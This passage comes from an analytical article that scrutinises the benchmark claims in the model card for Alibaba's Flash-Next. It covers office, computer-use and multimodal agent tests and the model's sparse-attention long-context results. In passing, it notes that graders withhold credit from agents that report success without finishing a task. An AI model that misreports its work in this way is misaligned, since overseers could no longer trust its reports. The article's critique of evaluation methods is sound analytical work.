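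EvalScope's *Toolathlon Official Service Wrapper* describes an official service that provides a common harness for Toolathlon. The service runs the applications, the agent loop and the grading, and the user supplies only the model. Alibaba does not say whether it used this service.

### JobBench

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers office work that people would like to hand over to an AI. It is based on a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated how much they wanted an AI agent to take over each duty in their jobs. Its 130 tasks come from 35 occupations with a high average rating and a large total wage bill, and are built around the duties that workers most wanted to delegate. Half the tasks form the main set, and the other half form an easier set that needs no web search.

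The agent receives a request and a folder of files, four on average and at most 15. Some may contradict each other. In one task for reporters, the agent compares water-quality data from several years with guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency, finds where pollution exceeded the limits, identifies the communities most at risk and prepares material for an article. It has 60 minutes and may use the web in the main set.

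An AI judge then grades the files that the agent produced. Each task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a particular figure is correct. The criteria are grouped into rubrics, each of which represents a chain of reasoning. If rubric $r$ has weight $w_r$, and $z_r$ is 1 when the work meets all its criteria and 0 otherwise, the score for the task is

$$s = \frac{\sum_r w_r z_r}{\sum_r w_r}.$$

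An agent gets no credit for a correct conclusion if it skipped a required check. As on NL2Repo-Bench, the score is an average of partial credit, so Flash-Next may have fully completed far fewer than 55.7% of the tasks.

The published checks on the grading are reassuring. Across several runs by different agents, 95.4% of the rubrics were passed by at least one agent, so nearly all are achievable. The default judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, gave average scores within 0.7 points of those from the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Alibaba does not say which judge it used.

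Flash-Next's score is surprisingly high. In May, the best of 36 model and harness combinations, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 45.9 on the main set. Alibaba does not specify which set it used, but its 36.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 equals the main-set result that Li and colleagues measured in the OpenClaw harness, so Alibaba probably copied that figure. If so, Flash-Next's 19.1-point lead over Opus may again compare two different harnesses.

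The lead over Qwen3.8-27B is even larger, at 22.3 points, whereas the two models differ by 3 to 9 points on the other three tests. The grading method could explain part of the larger gap, because requiring several criteria at once magnifies small differences. If every rubric had five criteria and a model met each of them independently with probability $q$, it would earn $q^5$ of the credit. Raising $q$ from 80% to 89% would then raise the score from 33% to 56%, about the gap between the two Qwen models. Real criteria are not independent and rubrics vary in length, so these figures are only illustrative.

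Speed may also affect scores. GPT-5.4 took 16.4 minutes per main-set task in the published experiments, so a model four times slower would often hit the 60-minute limit. Qwen3.8-27B uses more than four times as many parameters per token as Flash-Next. Whether this lowered its score depends on the hardware and time limit Alibaba used, and Alibaba has disclosed neither.

### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, including finance, law, manufacturing and video production. Sun, Han and colleagues worked with more than 250 experts to collect the tasks, which come from projects that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks. They keep about 90% of the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. Alibaba's results presumably come from some or all of the 150 public tasks.

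The agent works on a virtual machine with the relevant professional software installed. It can take screenshots, use the mouse and keyboard, run commands and write programs. In the published experiments, each run had a five-hour limit, and most took between tens of minutes and a few hours. Scripts grade nearly all the results against the expert's work. A few tasks, such as those that produce a video clip, need an AI judge, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

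Every task receives a score between 0 and 1. Pass@1 is the share of tasks with full marks, and the partial score is the average score over all tasks. Many tasks combine a basic condition with a measure of quality. For a program that controls a milling machine, for example, the grader might first check that the cutting tool never collides with anything, and then measure how closely the finished surface matches the design. Any collision reduces the score to zero, while a program that avoids collisions but cuts slightly inaccurately gets partial credit.

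The two numbers together show how far the model got on the tasks it did not complete. If $P$ is the pass rate and $S$ the average score, then the average score on the remaining tasks is

$$m = \frac{S - P}{1 - P}.$$

Flash-Next's average score on the tasks it fails is $(0.512 - 0.243)/(1 - 0.243)$, or about 36%. The same calculation gives 28% for Qwen3.8-27B and 24% for Qwen3.7-Plus. Flash-Next completes more tasks than the other two and also gets further on those it fails.

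Alibaba has not published scores for individual tasks, so the 36% average on failed tasks could reflect very different results. Flash-Next may have done about a third of the work on every failed task, or it may have scored zero on half of them and about 70% on the others. The second pattern would be more useful to someone who planned to finish the work by hand, provided that they could tell which results were nearly right. In either case, about three quarters of all tasks needed at least some correction.

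More persistence alone might not fix these failures. Sun and colleagues examined the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 failed in Claude Code and found that roughly three quarters of the failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agent often lacked specialist knowledge and wrote a makeshift script instead of using the professional software. No similar analysis of Flash-Next is available.

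Flash-Next's pass rate is slightly higher than the best result in the June paper, 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. Results on this test vary a great deal with the setup, so the similar scores do not show that the two models are equally capable. Sun and colleagues measured 15.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, while DeepSeek's model card, reproduced in Crusoe AI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, lists 25.7% for the same model. A different harness or selection of tasks could explain the gap of almost 10 points.

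### CoWorkBench and the problem of in-house tests

Alibaba describes CoWorkBench in a single footnote as an in-house benchmark of long office and productivity tasks in computer science, finance, law, medicine and other fields. The company appears not to have published the tasks, their number, the harness or the grading method. The *CoWorkBench* page on LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark scores, also describes the benchmark as internal and lists a score for only one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max (67.2%).

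Without access to the tasks, people outside Alibaba cannot check them for faults like those in SWE-bench Pro or tell what Flash-Next's score of 73.9 means. The score could be the share of tasks the model completed, or an average of partial credit, as in JobBench.

Even if the test tasks never appear in Alibaba's training data, the tests and the training data may share the same types of documents, tools and idea of a good report. A model trained this way learns to meet its maker's expectations, which may differ from those of a bank or a law firm. Developers can also run an in-house test repeatedly during training and keep the version that scores best.

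One advantage of keeping the tasks secret is that they stay out of other companies' training data. Sun and colleagues withhold most of their tasks for this reason, but they don't sell any of the models they test.

The other scores in the CoWorkBench row don't suggest a general bias against outside models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.2, higher than Qwen3.7-Plus and 5.7 points below Flash-Next. DeepSeek's model is the exception, scoring 20.0 points below Qwen3.7-Plus on CoWorkBench, although it beat Qwen3.7-Plus by 13.7 points on JobBench, 12.0 on Agents' Last Exam and 19.7 on Toolathlon Verified.

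One possible reason is that CoWorkBench requires the model to look at images, such as scanned pages or charts. Sun and colleagues had to give DeepSeek V4 a separate visual model because, unlike Claude and the three Qwen models, it cannot process images itself. Alternatively, DeepSeek V4 may have worked badly with the tools in Alibaba's harness. Testing either explanation would require access to the tasks.

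### Why the lead over DeepSeek's model varies

Flash-Next's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 ranges from 28.8 points to slightly less than nothing:

| Test | Flash-Next's lead | Test built by | Graded by | Probable source of DeepSeek's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWorkBench | 28.8 | Alibaba | not published | Alibaba |
| JobBench | 14.4 | team led from the University of Washington | AI judge | Alibaba |
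| Toolathlon Verified | 3.2 | team led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | scripts | DeepSeek |
| Agents' Last Exam, pass@1 | −0.9 | team led from the University of California, Berkeley | mostly scripts | DeepSeek |

The last column is inferred from the two companies' model cards. DeepSeek's card lists 70.3 for Toolathlon Verified and 25.2 for Agents' Last Exam, the same figures as in Alibaba's table. It has no scores for JobBench or CoWorkBench, so Alibaba probably measured those itself.

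DeepSeek's scores on two of the coding tests, 54.4 on DeepSWE and 54.2 on NL2Repo-Bench, also match those on its own card. According to Crusoe AI's copy, DeepSeek ran its coding tests in its own harness at maximum reasoning effort. Those two comparisons with Flash-Next therefore probably mix harnesses, although Alibaba's footnotes name only Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent.

Flash-Next leads by an average of only 0.1 points on the four tests for which Alibaba seems to have used DeepSeek's own figures. It leads by 6.5 points on SWE-bench Pro, 14.4 on JobBench and 28.8 on CoWorkBench, the three tests that Alibaba ran or probably ran itself. This pattern could arise without any intention to mislead, because Alibaba had little reason to spend weeks finding the best harness and settings for a competitor's model.

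The published JobBench experiments indicate how large the effect might be. Changing the harness moved a single model's score by up to 6.7 points (GPT-5.2 scored 34.3 in Codex and 27.6 in OpenClaw). Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from lowest to highest added 7.0 points. Together, the two effects would come to 13.7 points, just short of the 14.4-point lead. These figures come from other models, however, and DeepSeek's might be more sensitive to these settings. Poor settings could therefore explain much of the lead on JobBench, but probably not all of it.

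The work also differs. JobBench requires careful reading of source files and a well-argued report, while Toolathlon requires exact changes to records in business software. Flash-Next may be better than DeepSeek's model at the first and about equal at the second. Alibaba probably ran DeepSeek's model on both document-based tests and neither of the others, so the scores are not enough to distinguish this explanation from an effect of the settings.

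Training on similar tasks is a third possibility. The JobBench tasks have been on Hugging Face since the spring, so any developer could have trained on them or on imitations of them. Qwen3.8-27B, another of Alibaba's August models, trails DeepSeek's model on JobBench by 7.9 points, which suggests that Alibaba did not train all its August models this way. It could still have trained only Flash-Next this way.

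On CoWorkBench, by contrast, all three Qwen models beat DeepSeek's by at least 20 points, including the two that lose to it on each of the other three tests. Most of Flash-Next's 28.8-point lead must therefore come from CoWorkBench itself or the way Alibaba ran it, rather than from any special strength of the model. The lead is almost no reason to choose Flash-Next over DeepSeek's model. The JobBench result is better evidence that Flash-Next has an advantage in document-based work, although the size of that advantage is uncertain. The scores show no clear difference in operating business software.

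A single outside evaluator could settle the question most directly by running both models on JobBench with the same harness, judge and time limit. Artificial Analysis already runs two office tests of its own, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, which don't rely on companies to measure their own models.

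## Operating phones, computers and visual interfaces

The other five of Alibaba's 13 coding and agentic tests require the model to work with images. In AndroidWorld and OSWorld 2.0, the agent operates a phone or a desktop computer. ClawEval-MM covers work with videos, documents and images, while RecreationBench and Vision2Web have the agent build applications and websites. Unsloth's copy of the card gives these scores, in per cent:

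| Test | Graded by | Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | scripts | 84.5 | 81.9 | 81.0 | 62.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0, binary | mostly scripts | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.8 | – |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial | mostly scripts | 52.3 | 48.0 | 21.5 | – |
| ClawEval-MM, pass@3 | scripts and an AI judge | 64.4 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 52.5 |
| ClawEval-MM, average | scripts and an AI judge | 60.4 | 56.9 | 60.1 | 54.7 |
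| RecreationBench | not published | 49.9 | 47.1 | 30.2 | – |
| Vision2Web | GPT-5.4 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 42.1 | – |

Flash-Next ranks first in every row, tying on OSWorld 2.0's binary score. Alibaba names a harness only for Vision2Web.

### From screenshot to action

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes how this kind of test works in the original OSWorld. Each task has an instruction, a saved state of a virtual machine with certain files and windows open, and a script that checks the result. The agent works in a loop:

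1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns an action, such as a click at particular coordinates, a scroll or some text to type. On a phone, it can also swipe.
3. The harness carries out the action and takes a new screenshot.

The loop ends when the task is complete, an application crashes or the agent reaches its step limit. The script then checks the state of the machine, so an agent that reports success without completing the task gets no credit.

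*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can recognise the right button and still miss it because the coordinates it gives are slightly off. The screen can also change while the model is reasoning. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up drifts across a hotel booking page, so its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

### AndroidWorld

Google DeepMind developed AndroidWorld to grade agents automatically in real Android apps. Some older tests, such as MiniWoB++ (*AndroidWorld*, 2024), used simple synthetic websites. AndroidWorld has 116 hand-written tasks in 20 apps (*SE-GA*, 2026) and fills in details such as names, phone numbers and dates at random. If the task were to save a contact, each run could use a different name and number.

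The apps run on an emulated Pixel 6 phone. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) explains that the checker reads the phone's internal state and examines interface elements. The paper also points out that no automatic check ensures that every random combination of details gives a feasible task, and that the benchmark does not systematically vary the interface's appearance or the data already in the apps. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model handles phones with unfamiliar layouts.

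Flash-Next's 84.5% corresponds to 98 of the 116 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B's score to 95 and Qwen3.7-Plus's to 94, so all three scores are consistent with a single attempt at each task. Flash-Next's score alone has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a lead of three or four tasks could easily be chance. *cua-speedrun* (2026) cites work by Sahu and Pandey that found claims from single runs unreliable because results change from run to run.

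The 22.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is about four times the standard error of the difference, which is far too large to be due to chance, but the test setup could still explain part of it. Opus's 62.0% doesn't match a whole number of tasks (72 of 116 would be 62.1%), so Alibaba may have taken a rounded figure from elsewhere.

No outside evaluator appears to have published an AndroidWorld result for Flash-Next. The test is also poor at distinguishing between the best systems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes it as saturated for specialised agents on simpler single-app tasks.

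### Strict and partial grading on OSWorld 2.0

The original OSWorld has also become too easy for the best models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version, in which a typical task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, is much harder. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours each and use desktop programs and 31 imitation websites, including an email service and a bank.

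In one task, the user asks for help submitting a travel reimbursement claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, find receipts in the email account and match them to bank charges. It must also recover missing employee details from an earlier report. A new email that affects the claim can arrive while the agent is working. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is simulated by another model. It then has to check the form and submit it.

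The grader compares the final state with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. Epoch AI notes that checkpoints can carry different weights. The binary score corresponds to pass@1 on Agents' Last Exam, and the partial score corresponds to that benchmark's partial score.

Suppose the reimbursement task had 27 equally weighted checkpoints and an agent got everything right except one daily allowance and one attachment. Its partial score for the task would be 25/27, or 93%, and its binary score would be zero. Claude Opus 4.7 similarly collected much of the evidence but submitted the claim with incorrect allowance and attachment details.

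Flash-Next and Qwen3.8-27B both have a binary score of 19.4%, or 21 of the 108 tasks, though not necessarily the same 21. The standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points if the errors are independent, so one model could be several points better and still tie in a single run.

Flash-Next leads Qwen3.8-27B by 4.3 points on partial credit, 52.3 to 48.0. Both models completed the same number of tasks, so the lead comes entirely from the 87 tasks that each left unfinished. Flash-Next earned an average of 41% of the credit on these and Qwen3.8-27B earned 35%, by the same calculation as for Agents' Last Exam. If all checkpoints had equal weight, that would be about one and a half more checkpoints per unfinished task. The lead is smaller than the upper limit on its standard error, 6.8 points, so it may be due to chance.

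As on Agents' Last Exam, such an average can hide very different results. Partial progress may also be worth little if the agent has already submitted a faulty claim.

### Why Qwen3.7-Plus scored so low

Flash-Next completed seven times as many OSWorld 2.0 tasks as Qwen3.7-Plus, which completed three. Alibaba's figures for Qwen3.7-Plus, 2.8 and 21.5, are identical to those XLANG Lab measured in June. According to the paper, the team ran Qwen3.7-Plus with reasoning switched off, but Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard labels the same result "thinking".

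If the paper is correct, Qwen3.7-Plus did not reason before each action, while Flash-Next probably did. XLANG Lab also allowed Qwen3.7-Plus only one action per step. Letting Claude Opus 4.7 take several actions at once raised its binary score from 13.9% to 18.2%. Alibaba does not say whether Flash-Next could do the same, so much of the 16.6-point gap could come from differences in setup.

Alibaba's own specialised models for computer use are a closer comparison. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a binary score of 18.5 and a partial score of 48.4 for Qwen-CUA, and 21.2 and 53.3 for Qwen-CUA-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters. Flash-Next, a general model with 6 billion active parameters, falls between the two on both scores.

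To reach these scores, Qwen-CUA took an average of 219 steps and wrote about 245,000 tokens per task, according to the same paper. A run that long would nearly fill Flash-Next's native context window even without the screenshots, so the harness would probably have to discard or shorten earlier steps. XLANG Lab found that forgetting details gathered early in a task was one of the main failures of other agents.

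### Where the best models stand on OSWorld 2.0

By early December 2026, the best models were well ahead of Flash-Next. The results below come from XLANG Lab, Snorkel AI's leaderboard and Steel.dev, a site that tracks published scores:

| Model | Binary | Partial | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3 | 77.7 | best entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | Anthropic's own run, with modified tasks and grading |
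| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6 | OpenAI's own run on the offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2 | Google's own run on the offline subset |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 26.9 | 62.0 | entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | XLANG Lab's run on the June release |
| Flash-Next | 19.4 | 52.3 | Alibaba's own run, release not stated |

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score of any model XLANG Lab tested. Two months later, Flash-Next came within 1.2 points of Opus 4.8's binary score. The two models may have been tested on different releases of the benchmark, and XLANG Lab changed tasks and grading in a release dated 8 August.

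Companies also test on different sets of tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports that the offline subset has only 82 of the 108 tasks. Flash-Next's score of 19.4% matches 21 tasks solved out of 108 but no whole number of tasks out of 82, so Alibaba probably used the full set.

Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort twice on the same leaderboard, with binary scores of 44.33% and 31.43%, and does not explain the difference. The higher score is consistent with passing 43 of 97 tasks, so that run may have left some tasks out. Opus 5 is clearly ahead of Flash-Next on either score, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

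OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7. Alibaba gives no time per task for Flash-Next. The model's score is also still self-reported, since Snorkel AI's leaderboard has no entry for it and Steel.dev takes its figure from the model card.

### ClawEval-MM and an average above pass@3

ClawEval-MM is the multimodal part of a larger benchmark. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 101 multimodal tasks: 52 involve video, 22 involve documents and images, and 27 require code that produces something visual, such as a web page or an animation. An agent might have to find a moment in a video or combine information from several pages of a document.

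Each attempt receives a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = s_{\text{safety}} \times (\alpha\, s_{\text{completion}} + \beta\, s_{\text{robustness}}), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

Completion measures how much of the task the agent has done, and robustness measures how well it recovers when a tool fails. A forbidden action sets the safety factor, and therefore the whole score, to zero. An attempt passes if its score is above 0.75.

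The average is the mean score of all attempts, including those that failed. It can exceed pass@3 only when attempts can earn partial credit. For example, a model that always scored 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.5 on the other half would have a pass@3 of 50% and an average of 70%.

This is why Qwen3.7-Plus averages 60.1 but has a pass@3 of only 57.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 54.7 with a pass@3 of 52.5. Both earned substantial credit on tasks they never passed. Flash-Next passed 65 tasks at least once, seven more than Qwen3.7-Plus, but its average is only 0.3 points higher.

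Pass@3 also favours a model whose results vary, because one good attempt is enough. The Opus scores match those reported by Ye and colleagues, who ran it at temperature 0. If Alibaba ran its own models at the recommended temperature of 1.0, their attempts probably varied more, which could have given them an advantage.

Counting only the tasks passed in all three attempts, as Anthropic did on Toolathlon, gives a much lower figure. Ye and colleagues measured 24.8% for Opus, less than half its pass@3. Alibaba has not published this figure for Flash-Next, but it would be about 30% if the ratio were the same.

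### RecreationBench

In RecreationBench, another of Alibaba's in-house benchmarks, the agent has to recreate applications on Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. Alibaba says the benchmark tests "hybrid-agent abilities", which probably means that the agent both writes code and operates the interface.

Flash-Next scored 49.9, but Alibaba has not explained what the number measures. It could be the share of applications that work, an average of partial credit or a measure of visual similarity. As with CoWorkBench, outsiders cannot check the tasks or the grading. All three scores in the row belong to Qwen models, so the row offers no comparison with other companies' models. The scores suggest that Flash-Next improved on Qwen3.7-Plus, by 19.7 points, at a kind of work Alibaba considers important.

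### Vision2Web and grading by a model

In Vision2Web, the agent builds websites from pictures of how they should look. The tasks have three levels: static pages, interactive frontends, and complete websites with a working server. *WebCoder* (2026) describes the middle level, which has 66 tasks. Each task provides several page designs, written requirements and material such as images. The finished site must resemble the designs and let users move between pages correctly.

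A script would struggle to grade such work, because two good websites can have completely different code. *Vision2Web* (2026) therefore uses a second agent to test the functions. At each stage, this agent receives a goal, the actions to try, the result to check for and a record of the earlier stages. The functional score is the share of checks the website passes. A separate grader compares screenshots with the original designs.

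Alibaba ran the models in Claude Code and used a March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. The published score is an average over the three kinds of website, so Flash-Next could have scored 64.0 by doing very well on static pages and much worse on complete websites. Its 1.1-point lead over Qwen3.8-27B is too small to matter without scores for individual tasks. Its 21.9-point lead over Qwen3.7-Plus is more convincing if Alibaba used the same harness and judge for both models, as its footnote implies.

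The judge, GPT-5.4, comes from another company and is not among the models in the table, which avoids one obvious conflict of interest. In tests of professional conversations, Ye and colleagues found little sign that judges favour models from their own family. Claude Opus 4.6 led by 2.6 points when either a Claude model or GPT-5.4 served as both simulated user and judge, and by 5.3 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

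Ordinary mistakes by the AI judge are a greater concern. Ye and colleagues gave an AI judge the full transcripts of agents' work and the grading code, and it still missed 12 of 27 safety violations that their combination of scripts and AI grading had caught. On Vision2Web, an agent testing a website could miss a button and fail a site that works. A different judge may make different mistakes, so Alibaba's scores are not directly comparable with those in *WebCoder*, where GLM-4.6V grades the appearance.

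OSWorld 2.0 limits this risk by grading with scripts wherever possible. Model-based checks contribute only 11.5% of the total score and never more than half of the score for a single task. The model answers yes-or-no questions, and XLANG Lab tested each grading prompt on correct results and on wrong ones that looked similar.

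## Long-context retrieval and reasoning

An agent on a long task often needs a detail it read hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier. The coding and agentic tests measure this ability only indirectly, because a task can fail for many other reasons. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports results on two direct tests of retrieval from long inputs, RULER and MRCR. Flash-Next scores above 90% on both for inputs of up to 256K tokens. Near 1 million tokens, it scores 93% on RULER, but its MRCR score drops to 26%.

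### A fixed-size memory in three of every four layers

Language models usually use full attention in every layer. For each token, the layer stores a key for matching and a value that holds information. It compares each new token with the keys of all earlier tokens and draws mainly on the values of those that match best. Doubling the input length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

Flash-Next uses a cheaper method, Gated DeltaNet, in 36 of its 48 layers. These layers summarise everything so far in a matrix $S$ of fixed size. When a token with key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ arrives, the layer updates the matrix:

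$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t \left(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t\right)^{\top}.$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and scales down the old contents. The bracketed term is the difference between the new value and the one the matrix currently returns for the same key, and $\beta_t$ controls how much of this difference the layer writes. If a settings file gives a timeout of 30 seconds and a later edit changes it to 60, the layer can replace the old value instead of adding the new one to it.

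A matrix of fixed size cannot preserve every detail of a million tokens, so every fourth layer uses Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) to look up individual earlier tokens. These 12 layers still store a key and a value for every token, since any token could become relevant later. Based on the dimensions in Unsloth's copy of the model card, the keys and values take up 1,024 numbers per token in each layer, or about 25 GB across the 12 layers for 1 million tokens at 16 bits per number. Storing them in all 48 layers would take four times as much memory.

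### How Qwen Sparse Attention selects tokens

QSA saves computation by attending to only a small part of what it has stored. For each new token, a small component of the layer, the indexer, chooses that part:

1. It computes a compact key for every earlier token and averages these keys in blocks of four. An input of 1 million tokens gives 250,000 blocks.
2. It scores each block by how well the averaged key matches the new token.
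3. It picks the 512 blocks with the highest scores, which contain 2,048 tokens, and adds any recent tokens that do not yet fill a block.

The layer then applies ordinary attention to the selected tokens and ignores the rest. Without the normalisation and the position information, the score of block $b$ is

$$I_b = \sum_{h=1}^{4} \max\left(0,\; q_h \cdot \bar{k}_b\right),$$

where $q_1$ to $q_4$ are four queries that the indexer computes from the new token and $\bar{k}_b$ is the block's averaged key. The product $q_h \cdot \bar{k}_b$ is large when the query and the key match. Negative products count as zero, so a poor match with one query cannot cancel a good match with another.

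The 2,048 selected tokens make up about 0.2% of a 1-million-token input and 0.8% of a 256K input. Each of the 12 layers makes a new selection for every token, so the model isn't limited to the same 2,048 tokens throughout an answer. It can use one passage for the first sentence and a different one for the second.

Averaging could hide one important token among three irrelevant ones. To address this, Qwen first trained the indexer to imitate full attention, rating each block by the highest attention any of its four tokens received. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on about 200 billion tokens, in sequences of 256K. In experiments on a smaller model, sparse attention without this second stage clearly lowered the RULER score, and adding the stage restored it to the level of full attention.

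### RULER

RULER extends an older test, "needle in a haystack", in which a model has to find one sentence in a long, unrelated text. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, describe 13 automatically generated tasks of four kinds:

- In retrieval tasks, the text contains sentences that assign "magic numbers" to keywords, and the model has to return the number or numbers for a given keyword. Other keywords with their own numbers serve as distractors.
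- In the tracing task, the text contains statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, far apart from each other. The model has to list every variable that equals 12345.
- In aggregation tasks, the model has to name the most frequent words in a long list.
- In question answering, the passage with the answer lies among many irrelevant ones.

*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) gives an example of the last kind. The question asks for the address of the pub whose landlord is Mick Carter, a character in a British soap opera. Document 170 names the pub, document 252 gives its address, and more than a thousand other documents are irrelevant.

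A program grades the answers by checking whether they contain the expected words or numbers. If a task has several correct items, the model gets credit for the share it found.

### MRCR with eight needles

In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for short texts on various topics. In the eight-needle version, which Qwen used, eight of the requests are identical. For example, the user might ask for a riddle about cars eight times and get a different riddle each time. The model then has to reproduce one of them, such as the sixth, and put a given random string in front of it.

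An answer without the random string scores zero. Otherwise, a program compares the answer with the correct text character by character. The score is $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the combined length of the two texts. For example, a 500-character answer that matches 450 characters of a 500-character correct text would score 0.9.

A wrong riddle still earns a little credit because any two English texts share some character sequences, which affects how low scores should be read. A model that found all eight riddles but chose among them at random would be right one time in eight. If a wrong riddle earned 10% on average, the model would score $0.125 + 0.875 \times 0.1$, or about 21%.

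### Sparse against full attention

Qwen compared Flash-Next with a version of the same model that kept full attention in every fourth layer. The scores are in per cent:

| Test | Input length | Full attention | QSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | up to 128K | 99.84 | 99.89 |
| RULER | 128K–256K | 99.81 | 99.62 |
| RULER | 256K–512K | 97.65 | 98.95 |
| RULER | 512K–1M | 90.08 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 8 needles | 128K | 97.14 | 95.98 |
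| MRCR, 8 needles | 256K | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 8 needles | 512K | 30.66 | 40.53 |
| MRCR, 8 needles | 1M | 20.71 | 26.44 |

Up to 256K tokens, the two versions score almost the same. QSA lowers the MRCR score by about one point and the RULER score by almost nothing, although it attends to less than 1% of the longest inputs in this range. This is good evidence that the indexer usually selects the right blocks.

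QSA does better on both tests beyond 256K, and its largest lead is 9.9 points on MRCR at 512K. Qwen does not report the number of test conversations. If there were 100 at each length, the standard error would be at most 6.7 points for that lead and at most 6.0 points for the lead at 1M, which is only 5.7 points. QSA leads in all four comparisons, however, so a small real advantage is plausible.

Sparse attention might have an advantage because it excludes most of the irrelevant text. Full attention gives every earlier token some weight, and a million tiny weights can add up. Suppose one relevant token has a matching score 10 points above all the others, which are equal. Its share of the attention is $e^{10}/(e^{10} + n - 1)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the layer attends to. With 1 million tokens the share is about 2%, and with 2,048 it is about 91%. Real texts contain many partial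 matches, so the actual difference is certainly smaller.

All these scores almost certainly come from the model before post-training, since Qwen introduced QSA in the last part of pretraining and published the comparison alongside tests of base models. A base model can do MRCR because the prompt starts with solved examples that show the task.

Qwen has not published RULER or MRCR scores for the finished Flash-Next, and post-training could raise or lower them. Qwen found two design changes that looked harmless in pretraining but caused problems later. One of them, removing position information from the full-attention layers, made the post-trained model much more likely to keep writing without stopping.

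### Why the tests diverge beyond 256K

With QSA, the MRCR score falls by 3 points between 128K and 256K, then by 52 points between 256K and 512K. If longer text were the main problem, the decline would probably be more gradual. The steep drop comes after 256K, which is both the end of the native window and the length of the sequences on which Qwen trained the sparse attention. According to EvalScope's *OpenAI MRCR*, the benchmark groups inputs into ranges such as 128K–256K and 256K–512K. If Qwen's column headings give the upper ends of these ranges, every input in the 512K column was longer than the native window.

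The window matters because of how the model represents positions. The QSA layers rotate parts of each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position. When the layer compares a query at position $m$ with a key at position $n$, the rotation of the $j$-th pair of numbers contributes an angle of

$$(m - n)\,\theta_j,$$

where $\theta_j$ is a fixed speed that differs from pair to pair. The comparison therefore reflects how far apart the two tokens are. In training with 256K sequences, the model never saw a distance of 500,000 tokens, and the slowly rotating pairs reach angles there that are new to it.

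YaRN, the method Qwen recommends for longer inputs, slows these pairs down. At a factor of 4, a distance of 1 million tokens produces the same angle in the slowest pairs as 250,000 tokens did before, which is within the range the model was trained on. The fast pairs, which distinguish neighbouring tokens, barely change. But the slow pairs now separate distant positions less sharply. For inputs of around 524,288 tokens, Qwen advises a factor of 2, which causes less distortion.

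Blurred positions do little harm on most RULER tasks, because only one sentence in the text contains the keyword from the question, and the layer can find it by content wherever it is. On MRCR, the eight requests have identical content, so the model has to track their order across the whole conversation to identify the sixth. The Gated DeltaNet layers may not help much with this, because identical requests produce similar keys and later requests partly overwrite earlier ones.

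MRCR also requires the model to copy an entire text, whereas a RULER answer is usually a few words or numbers. If the model switches from the sixth riddle to the seventh halfway through, it loses much of the credit.

Qwen did not publish scores for the individual RULER tasks, so Flash-Next's performance may have varied more across them than its average of 93.00 suggests. If Qwen weighted all 13 tasks equally, Flash-Next could have scored 93 on every task, or 9 on one task and 100 on the other 12.

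At 1M tokens, the MRCR score of 26.44 is only slightly above the 21% from the guessing example. Flash-Next may therefore still find the riddles at that length but fail to distinguish between them. The published average doesn't show whether the model copied the wrong riddle or produced something else, so checking this would require the individual answers.

Qwen does not say whether it used YaRN for inputs beyond 256K. If it did, the scores show roughly what users can expect from the extended window, at least before post-training. If it ran the model on longer inputs without any adjustment, YaRN might improve the MRCR scores considerably. Anyone with enough memory to run the released weights could test this by running MRCR at YaRN factors of 1, 2 and 4.

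Within the native window, the MRCR scores are very high by the standards of the previous year. Mai and Attia compared models on inputs of up to 128K tokens, and the best scored only 25.6%. Their sample may have contained a different mix of two, four and eight needles, but this could hardly explain a gap of about 70 points.

### Reasoning across documents

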